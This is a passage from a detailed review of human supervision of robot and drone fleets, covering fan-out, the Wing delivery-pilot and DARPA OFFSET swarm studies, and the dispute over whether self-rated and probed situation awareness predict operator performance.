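Adekoya and colleagues attribute the ratings to the shared map, but only the pairs in the same room were allowed to talk, and talking could easily explain the ratings. In the separate communication experiment at Worcester, 14 people said they understood their partner's intentions better when they could only talk than when they could only see each other's actions on the display. They gave the highest ratings when they had both. The 18 participants in *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy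 and colleagues, 2021) also did best with the combination.

The HORUS study did not test what people knew about the robots. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, also from 2026, did use freeze probes. Sixteen people in eight pairs searched a simulated nuclear plant, one driving a ground robot and the other flying a drone. Both robots were under manual control, so these people were drivers, not supervisors. Every pair worked in three conditions:

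| Average | Together, shared view | Apart, shared view | Together, separate views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-probe accuracy | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Rating of mutual awareness | 5.96 | 5.46 | 3.53 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Mission time | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |

The shared view improved more than ratings. For pairs who sat together, it raised accuracy by almost 22 percentage points (p < .001), and with it they had fewer collisions and finished sooner. But the shared view also contained more information, because it showed both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras, while people with separate views saw only their own robot's camera.

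The paper does not describe the questions. If some were about the partner's robot, people with separate views could answer those only from what their partner had told them. In that case, the shared view raised the level of awareness people could reach, much as the map zones did for students watching the Autonomous Squad Member.

The pictures were only one source of awareness. Pairs who were apart had the same shared view as pairs who sat together, and they spoke more (250 words per mission against 158), but their accuracy was 11 points lower (p = .002). This may be because they could not see where their partner was looking or pointing. Yet they rated their mutual awareness only slightly lower (5.46 against 5.96), and that difference was not statistically significant (p = .13).

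## Delivery pilots supervising up to a hundred drones

The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can manage without attention, and on how long it takes to deal with when it needs some. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used these two times in a measure they named *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

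fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

If each search robot in a team can explore for 90 seconds before it needs new instructions, and instructing it takes 15 seconds, fan-out is (90 + 15) / 15 = 7. After instructing one robot, the operator has just enough time to instruct six others before the first needs attention again.

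Interaction time includes finding out what the robot has been doing, so a better display can raise fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Cutting each interaction from 15 seconds to 10 would raise fan-out from seven to ten. Greater autonomy can help far more. If each robot could explore unattended for ten minutes, fan-out would be 41 even with the old display.

Most published estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, are small. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 for a search robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in the simulated searches in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns.

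*FleetScape* (2026) still used fan-out to choose fleet sizes for a test of a mixed-reality display. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were 5-second launches after charging, and the rest took roughly 38 or 51 seconds. Those times give a fan-out of 9 to 12.

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, but several may need it at once. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practicing a test-tube task needed 42 seconds of human help in 1,365 seconds. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy only 31% of the time. But if their requests came at random moments, roughly a quarter would come while the operator was helping another robot.

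The formula also assumes that the operator deals with robots one at a time. Ordering a whole group takes little longer than ordering one robot, so group orders can raise fan-out considerably. Robots that depend on each other, like the ones walking in a triangle at Bar-Ilan, lower fan-out because the operator can't leave one alone while attending to another.

### Six pilots at Wing

Delivery drones are an extreme case because they may not need individual attention. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues studied six working pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company, in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024). Wing's software assigns the orders, and the drones fly the deliveries themselves. The pilots watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and pause launches if flying becomes unsafe.

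The drones in the study were simulated, but the pilots used Wing's real interface at one of its training sites. The left monitor showed the drones in flight over the Dallas–Fort Worth area, with a short weather report in the top corner. A map of crewed aircraft filled most of the right monitor. It showed real traffic and simulated aircraft that the researchers had added.

Each pilot did two one-hour trials on the same day. In the first, three pilots supervised drones from 10 launch sites, which Wing calls nests, and the other three supervised about the same number of drones from 24 nests. In the second, all six supervised the larger fleet.

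| | First trial, 10 nests | First trial, 24 nests | Second trial, 24 nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drones in flight, target | 25–30 | 25–30 | 80–100 |
| Drones in flight, average | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Workload estimated from sensors, out of 100 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from pilots' ratings, out of 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

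The larger fleet averaged 90 drones in the first week of the study and 62 in the second, and never exceeded 96. The researchers could not find out why the average fell.

The sensors took measurements such as heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. The researchers counted scores from 20 to 59 as normal and 60 or more as overload. The pilots never came close to overload, and some of their scores were below 20. The pilots' own ratings were also low, on a scale where the lowest possible rating was 14.3.

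These results were very different from the predictions of a computer model that the researchers had built. It assumed that workload rises with the logarithm of the number of drones, because people scan a crowded display more efficiently than they would check each drone separately:

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n),

where *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone and *n* is the number of drones. Going from 29 drones to 76 should therefore raise monitoring workload by about 18%. The full model predicted overall scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, well into overload. The measured workload was about a third of that and barely changed.

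### The missed weather report

The high scores on the awareness questions are less convincing because only one event in each hour-long trial required pilots to do anything. The trials had six ten-minute blocks, always in the same order. Nothing unusual happened in the first, third and fifth. One simulated aircraft flew near the drones in the second block and two did in the fourth, but the researchers designed these encounters so that pilots would not need to pause launches. In the last block, the weather report changed to high winds or, with the larger fleet, low cloud, and pilots had to respond.

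The researchers asked pilots three live probe questions in every block. The first tested comprehension. After two minutes, pilots said which aircraft was the most erratic. The other two tested projection. After four and a half minutes, pilots said whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. After eight minutes, they said whether they expected its operability to change in the next two. None of the questions tested perception.

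A pilot who noticed none of the events could still expect to get about 15 of the 18 questions right, or 83%, by naming any aircraft and always answering "no". The right answer to both projection questions was always "no", although in the weather block that answer counted only if the pilot had already paused launches. For the comprehension question, any aircraft on the map counted as correct unless a simulated one was present. In the block with one simulated aircraft, that aircraft usually appeared after the question.

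The weather questions were a much better test. The counts below come from the published percentages and the researchers' account of the errors.

| Correct answers | Smaller fleets | Larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 of 108 | 104 of 108 |
| First projection question after the weather changed | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Second projection question after the weather changed | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

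In the smaller-fleet trials, four of the six pilots answered wrongly more than two minutes after the report changed, and three were still wrong at almost six minutes. Adams and colleagues think pilots who had not paused had probably not noticed the change. But they also counted "yes" as wrong, so a pilot who had just seen the report and was about to pause would have been marked wrong for a sensible answer.

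The weather report was a line of aviation code, and the change in it was easy to miss. The wind entry went from "16012KT" to "17022KT", meaning the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22. *Attune* lists four things that predict where operators look: how much something stands out, how likely they think it is to change, how valuable the information is, and how much effort it takes to look. The wind was valuable information, but two changed digits hardly stand out. Pilots spent only about 4% of their recorded looking time on the weather report, compared with 57% on the map of crewed aircraft.

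The pilots' expectations probably mattered too. The researchers told the last four pilots, but not the first two, to expect an update around 45 minutes into the trial. By the second trial, all six had already seen the weather change once.

Wing's pilots might do better at work than in the study, which showed them the weather on a text slide because the researchers could not alter the readings on the pilots' usual weather tools. An indicator that turned red when the wind exceeded the limit for flying would probably have helped more than a smaller fleet, since these pilots were not too busy to read the report. They seem to have become less vigilant because automation left them little to do, a problem that Kaber and Endsley described.

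### Does the study debunk the old theory?

Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk the traditional theory" that pilots perform worse with more drones. The workload results count against a simple version of that theory, in which every extra drone adds to the pilot's work. But the study cannot show that fleet size does not affect awareness.

One reason is that every pilot supervised the larger fleet second. By then they knew the questions and had dealt with similar events, and the researchers attribute the improvement on the weather questions to learning. Learning could also have hidden a drop in accuracy caused by the extra drones. Several pilots said their workload was higher at the start of the first trial because they did not know what to expect, so practice could also have hidden an increase in workload. The researchers could have separated the effects of practice and fleet size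 by giving half of the pilots the larger fleet first.

Six people are also too few to show that awareness stayed the same. Five of the six answered the first weather question correctly with the larger fleet. If many more pilots took the same test, the share who got it right could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

The pilots also had very little to do. In the study, they could control the drones only by pausing launches. They could not order drones to land, which Wing's pilots can do but rarely need to, and they did not have to talk to staff at the nests. A pause applies to the whole fleet, so it takes the same time with 90 drones as with 30.

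The results therefore do not contradict fan-out. If a drone never needs individual attention, its neglect time is as long as its flight and its interaction time is close to zero, so the formula allows a very large fleet. The old limit of about eight robots came from robots that needed new instructions every minute or so. Wing has removed most of the reasons for that limit, at least while its drones work as intended, but the trials did not test what happens when several drones fail together.

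Wing's involvement is another reason for caution. The company supplied the pilots, simulator, interface and procedures, and its staff triggered the simulated aircraft. The research was partly meant to inform regulators, whose decisions affect how many pilots Wing has to employ. However, the listed authors are at Oregon State University, the funding came through the Universities Space Research Association, and the paper includes the details that make the weather result look bad. The more likely problem is that the pilots paid closer attention than they would on an ordinary shift because they knew their employer's system was being tested.

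In a later study by some of the same researchers, described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), certified pilots supervised only four simulated firefighting aircraft while taking radio instructions and avoiding other traffic. They managed successfully, but performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two arrived at once from distant places. Supervising four drones that need commands can therefore be harder than supervising 90 that don't.

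### The swarm at Fort Campbell

Supervisors in OFFSET, a military programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had much more to do than Wing's pilots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from an exercise in November 2021, in which a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent drones and ground robots to search a mock town. On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles ready and added simulated ones.

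The vehicles planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and flew back when their batteries ran low. The commander could start a prepared plan or order a search of a building and let the software choose which vehicles to send, so one order could move dozens of them.

Over 12 shifts, 3.2% of the 12,181 workload estimates from sensors on the commanders exceeded the overload threshold. This figure is uncertain because the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average for visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. Watching the swarm therefore added the same amount to the estimate however many vehicles were moving.

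The number of vehicles does not seem to have been the main cause of overload. The longest spell of overload, just over four minutes, came when a failing network had kept nearly the whole fleet on the ground and the commander was trying to get orders through. On another day, overload was more common during the 35 minutes when important visitors were watching (16% of estimates) than afterwards (5%), even though the team added 30 simulated vehicles after the visitors left.

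Choosing vehicles by hand was also hard work. On some shifts, the commander had to select the simulated drones individually, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby. One commander felt "red lined" at such times and said the work left no attention for higher-level tasks. This would be expected from fan-out, since the commander was again handling vehicles one at a time.

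The researchers did not test situation awareness, but one commander described losing it. The commander said the team was "flying blind" when it kept sending out vehicles even though the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

The commander also did not run the swarm alone. Other people watched for danger and changed batteries, and a team member sometimes told the commander which orders to give. Both commanders had helped to build the system. On the day of the visit, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and they were not all active at once. In The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams calls the work a first step towards the data that large delivery fleets would need.

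### When the fleet grows or shrinks

Both studies are mostly about fleet size, but a supervisor also has to cope with changes in size. A delivery fleet shrinks when the pilot pauses launches and grows again when launches resume.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues ran an online experiment with 34 people for *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). Each person watched seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours crossed a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and afterwards the viewer had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

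People tended to rate their workload higher after the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next, and lower after it rose by two, than when they had seen the same number twice in a row. Changes of four drones produced a similar but weaker pattern, which disappeared with larger changes. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but it was worse after the number rose by eight and better after it fell by eight.

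Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort lingers after a small decrease, while a large change lets people reset mentally. A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people may have kept their rating close to the one they had just given, which would make it too high after a decrease and too low after an increase. The researchers also predicted that larger jumps would shift workload ratings more, and they count this prediction as supported even though the shifts got smaller. They report no significance tests, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern is due to chance.

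The task also differed from Wing's because viewers had to track every drone in case it was the one that vanished. The number of drones is likely to matter in that kind of task. *From One to Many* (2024) likewise found that people interacting with a swarm rated the task as harder when more of its robots were active. Delivery pilots rarely need to track individual drones, and software can report a missing one immediately.

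### Rules on drones per pilot

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107 rules for small drones prohibit one person from operating several aircraft at once, according to *Establish pilot proficiency requirements for multi UAS components* by ASSURE, a research centre that works with the FAA. However, Robotics 24/7's *FAA Completes Four Pilots in Its Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration Pilot Program* reports that the agency has granted waivers for flying multiple aircraft.

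A limit on drones per pilot is easy to enforce, but it poorly reflects how hard the job is. By that measure, the four firefighting aircraft would be safer to supervise than Wing's 90 drones. Regulators could instead ask how often drones need the pilot, how many might need help at once, and how quickly pilots notice events that only they can handle. But the evidence for any particular limit is thin, and much of it comes from one group. Adams led the Wing and firefighting studies, co-wrote the OFFSET study, and is the contact for ASSURE's review.

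The second phase of the Wing study could help, but no results from it appear to have been published. The researchers plan to vary the size of the area, how densely drones fill it and how much the terrain differs from place to place. The first phase gives some reason to study this, because pilots with 24 nests clicked and scrolled almost twice as often as pilots with 10 nests, although they had about the same number of drones in flight. But each group had only three pilots, and individual pilots varied from 83 to 548 actions per trial. To test awareness properly, the second phase would also need more events like the wind change, at unpredictable times, so that "no" was sometimes the wrong answer.

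## Whether operators' own ratings track their awareness

Many tests of robot displays end by asking people how aware they felt. In a meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (2020), Mica Endsley examined whether researchers can trust the answers. She combined results from many studies that had measured awareness with both self-ratings and probe questions, and compared how much people thought they knew with how much they got right.

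Self-ratings mostly did not match probe scores. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) summarises her results. Some studies found a moderate correlation between SART and the probes, but most found no significant one. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.) Results for another questionnaire, the Crew Awareness Rating Scale, were inconsistent. A questionnaire for jobs in which little happens agreed with SAGAT, but only in one study, of simulated train driving.

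Judging by these results, self-ratings are a poor but not worthless guide to awareness. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so small studies would usually miss a weak relation. Moens and colleagues found no evidence on the validity of self-ratings apart from Endsley's review. Endsley invented SAGAT, the main rival method, but many different researchers ran the studies she reviewed.

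### What people rate instead

Endsley's explanation is that people do not know what they have missed, so their ratings reflect how confident they feel and how hard they had to work. A better display could therefore lower the ratings. Suppose ten things happen that a supervisor needs to know about. With the old display, the supervisor notices six and understands five, and so feels aware of 83% of what matters (five out of six), when the true figure is 50%. With a new display, the supervisor notices all ten and understands seven. True awareness has risen to 70%, but the supervisor now knows about three things they did not understand, and may feel less aware than before.

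Moens and colleagues describe a study that supports the point about confidence. Participants answered probe questions and said how sure they were of their answers. People with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate.

How well a mission went can also affect ratings. An operator whose robots found every casualty may conclude that they knew what was going on, even if they were just lucky, while one who lost a robot to a hardware fault may rate their awareness too low.

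*The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* (2024) shows the effect of workload most clearly. In this study, 21 pilots with little flying experience used a flight simulator with and without a second task. They filled in a longer form of SART, in which each part is the sum of several ratings. The understanding scores below are calculated from the other three rows.

| Average SART score | Flying only | Flying with a second task |
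|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Demand on attention | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Supply of attention | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Combined score | 21.5 | 18.0 |

The combined score fell by 3.5 points (p < .001). Only about 0.7 points of that came from the understanding ratings, whose change was not quite significant (p = .054). The rest came from the attention ratings, so the pilots mainly reported being busier.

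Workload can lower SART scores, but Moens and colleagues mention studies in which people who reported more workload also had higher scores. The formula allows this because people who concentrate harder on a difficult task may rate their supply of attention higher.

### Workload ratings as a substitute

If people cannot rate their awareness well, a designer might ask about workload instead. People can at least feel how hard they are working, and a supervisor with spare capacity should have more time to look around. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely the two are related. Participants operated unmanned vehicles to carry out inspections for a space station. The researchers measured workload with ratings and with a secondary task, which people usually do worse when the main task takes up more of their capacity.

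Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but individuals differed a great deal. Awareness correlated with only one of the two workload measures for half of the participants, with neither for another 30%, and with both for the remaining 20% or so.

If a designer tested a display on ten people like these and collected only workload ratings, the ratings would be related to awareness for between two and seven of them. The exact number depends on how many of the five people for whom only one measure worked had workload as that measure. The average rating could still correctly indicate whether awareness rose or fell, but it would be a poor guide to any particular operator's awareness.

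Some of these differences between people may be noise. If each person was measured ten times, a person's correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be significant, and someone whose true correlation was 0.5 would fall short of that about two times in three. So the 30% may include people whose awareness did fall as they got busier.

A bigger problem with using workload ratings to choose a display is that a display can reduce workload in ways that do not help awareness. The inspection experiment shows only what happens to awareness as workload rises. Putting scattered information in one place would probably help, but a display might also leave operators with so little to do that they stop checking. Wing's pilots had low workload scores when several of them missed the change in the wind.

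Awareness also seems to involve more than having spare capacity. Endsley and co-authors (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 29 people during a vigilance task and a set of computer tasks at three levels of difficulty. An index of engagement calculated from the recordings predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, difficulty and performance. Such a measure could be useful in real operations, where nobody can pause the robots to question their operators. However, Moens and colleagues warn that physiological measures also respond to workload and stress, so other laboratories would need to repeat the result with people supervising robots.

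### Does probed awareness predict performance?

Probes are useful only if the knowledge they test helps people do the job. Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* and concluded that it does. On average, SAGAT scores had a correlation of 0.46 with performance, and SPAM scores had a correlation of 0.41.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley had reached these figures. She counted a paper as full support for the claim that awareness predicted performance if it contained at least one significant positive correlation, however many other correlations it reported. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly significant.

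The first step makes success very likely. The papers typically tested 24 people and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has a 41% chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 79%.

The second step inflates the average. With 24 people, a correlation below about 0.27 would not have counted as nearly significant, so Endsley would have left it out. The average of the remaining correlations must be above that, even if the true relation is close to zero.

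Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the 46 papers in this part of the review, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. About half of these correlations were not significant, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

They add that 92% of the correlations (222 of 241) were below Endsley's average. This is probably an estimate from their statistical model, not a count. A count would leave only 19 correlations above the average, but if the 117 significant correlations averaged about 0.46, many more than 19 of them should have been above it. The main criticism does not depend on the 92% figure.

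Endsley selected results on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, which is fair. Knowing the robots' battery levels will not help a supervisor recognise a casualty on video, and including that correlation would make awareness look less useful than it is. But she used statistical significance to decide which correlations were relevant. She could have avoided this problem by deciding, before looking at the results, which kinds of knowledge should help with which tasks.

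Even the lower figure may be too high. Bakdash and colleagues counted another 139 correlations that researchers had tested but either left out of their papers or described only as not significant. If those averaged zero, a simple average of all 380 correlations would be about 0.18.

Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors then did their own meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, and individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, then with a correlation of 0.26, about 58% of the better-informed half of a large group of operators would also be in the better-performing half. The figure would be 50% if awareness made no difference, and 65% with Endsley's 0.46.

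### How much should the weak correlation count?

Bakdash and co-authors conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Their estimate of the correlation is more trustworthy than Endsley's, but there are two reasons to be cautious about their conclusion.

One is that unreliable tests weaken correlations. A person who answers only a few probe questions may get a high or low score by luck. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which the reliability of a probe test ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 would mean no random error. If the probes in a typical study had a reliability of 0.5 and the performance measure 0.8, a true correlation of 0.41 would appear as

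0.41 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.26.

A second problem is that these correlations mostly compare people, while a designer wants to compare displays. If a display makes robot 3's failing signal obvious, every supervisor will know about it, so that knowledge cannot explain why some of them do better than others. It could still matter, because a display that hid the signal might cause all of them to lose the robot. A correlation can also overstate how much knowledge matters. Some people may do well on both the questions and the task because they are quick or experienced, in which case teaching them more facts about the robots would not help.

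Endsley does not seem to have published a reply. The publication list of her company, SA Technologies, contains none, but it ends in 2021, soon after the critique appeared.

Two syntheses from 2026 do little to settle the dispute. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and reports a moderate positive relation between awareness and performance. Among the seven factors it examines that might affect awareness, task type had the strongest association, so designers should test a display on the task it is meant for.

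Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier reviews, which drew on at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness, and they recommend SAGAT as the best current method. In Endsley's 2021 review, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of the studies that looked for one, compared with 64% for SPAM. But Bakdash and colleagues say Endsley again counted a study as a success if it had at least one significant result.

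Moens and colleagues mention this criticism but are partly reassured because Endsley's two reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different authors. That breadth should reduce worries that the evidence comes from one laboratory, but it does not correct for selecting the favourable results from each study.

Their practical advice is less controversial. They recommend stopping the task two or three times, three to six minutes apart, asking 10 to 15 questions each time, and publishing the questions. Many tests of robot displays don't meet these recommendations. The first Manitoba pilot studies, for example, stopped people about every two minutes.

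### A swarm experiment with ratings, probes and performance

Few experiments with robots have measured performance together with both self-rated awareness and awareness tested with probe questions. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured all three to find a performance measure that reflects awareness. They propose a framework in which researchers first list what an operator needs to know, then use the list to write SAGAT questions and design the interface.

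In the trial, 31 people each used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find the source of a signal. The robots searched by themselves, sharing information with their neighbours. They could avoid ordinary obstacles but could not detect hazards such as fire, which disabled any robot that entered. Operators received text alerts about the hazards and marked those areas on a map to keep the robots out. They could also swipe to push nearby robots in a direction.

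Each person did three five-minute tasks, in which the hazards were scattered, moving or spreading, and then did all three again. Every task stopped twice for 14 questions, and people filled in SART at the end. The main performance measure was the distance between the target and the centre of the group of surviving robots.

In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores got their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance). Perception and projection scores correlated more strongly with distance (−0.64 and −0.60) than comprehension scores did (−0.32). SART scores did not correlate significantly with distance.

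This support for probes over ratings is weaker than it looks. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it contained more significant correlations, which is a milder form of the selection that Bakdash and colleagues criticised. They also chose distance as their main measure of performance because it correlated with SAGAT, then used the same correlation as evidence that awareness improves performance.

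Good performance may also have made the questions easier. Operators needed to know, among other things, where the robots were and how many were near the target. An operator can answer such questions at a glance when nearly all the robots have gathered around the target, but they are much harder when the robots are scattered across the map. Some of the correlation could therefore come from good performance raising awareness scores, rather than from awareness improving performance.

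It is unclear whether people's SART self-ratings agreed with their SAGAT scores. Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the two, which would mean that people who knew more rated themselves as less aware. But they say it shows that people who knew more also felt more aware, so either the minus sign or the description must be wrong.

With spreading hazards, the typical SART rating for understanding rose from 15 to 17 between rounds, mainly because people rated the situation as more familiar. Their overall SAGAT scores and the distance to the target did not change significantly. Familiarity is part of SART's understanding score, so people can score higher just because they have done the task before.

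Distance to the target is also a doubtful substitute for probes. Even at face value, a correlation of −0.61 means that awareness accounts for only about 37% of the variance in people's distance rankings. An operator could do well because, by chance, the robots started in a good place or the hazards stayed out of their way.

### What a designer can infer from praise

When users say that a display helps them, a designer can reasonably conclude that they find it acceptable and would probably use it, which matters because operators may ignore a display they dislike. Praise is much weaker evidence that the display will help them notice more. Qu and colleagues found that people wearing glasses tended to be more confident of noticing changes but were no better at noticing hazards. In the first Manitoba pilot, perceived performance varied with the display, but recall did not reliably do so.

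How far praise should change a designer's mind depends on how often people praise displays that do not work. Suppose half of all new displays improve awareness, and users praise 80% of the ones that do and 60% of the ones that don't. The probability that a praised display improves awareness is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%,

only slightly better than the 50% the designer started with.

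Specific complaints are often more useful than ratings. The operator who complained of not knowing what to do when the Robot Health Bar turned amber had seen the change but not understood it. People can accurately report that kind of problem, but not a change they never saw.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* advises military testers to use objective measures for any system designed to improve awareness, and to compare the new system with the one it replaces. For a system that might affect awareness but is not meant to improve it, the review suggests well-tested self-ratings may be enough to check that awareness has not fallen. This second recommendation is risky for robot displays. A new video window that draws attention away from the signal icons would reduce awareness without users realising, so their ratings might not fall.

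Self-ratings become more useful when researchers collect them alongside probes. Moens and colleagues point out that people need to judge their own awareness accurately to monitor well and respond when automation fails. A designer could ask supervisors how sure they are of each answer about the robots, then look for confident wrong answers.

Suppose supervisors using one display answer 30 of 40 questions correctly but are sure of 8 of their 10 wrong answers. With another display, they answer 28 correctly but are sure of 2 of their 12 wrong answers. Recall is better with the first display, and self-rated awareness would probably be higher too. The second may still be safer, because its users usually know when they need to look again.
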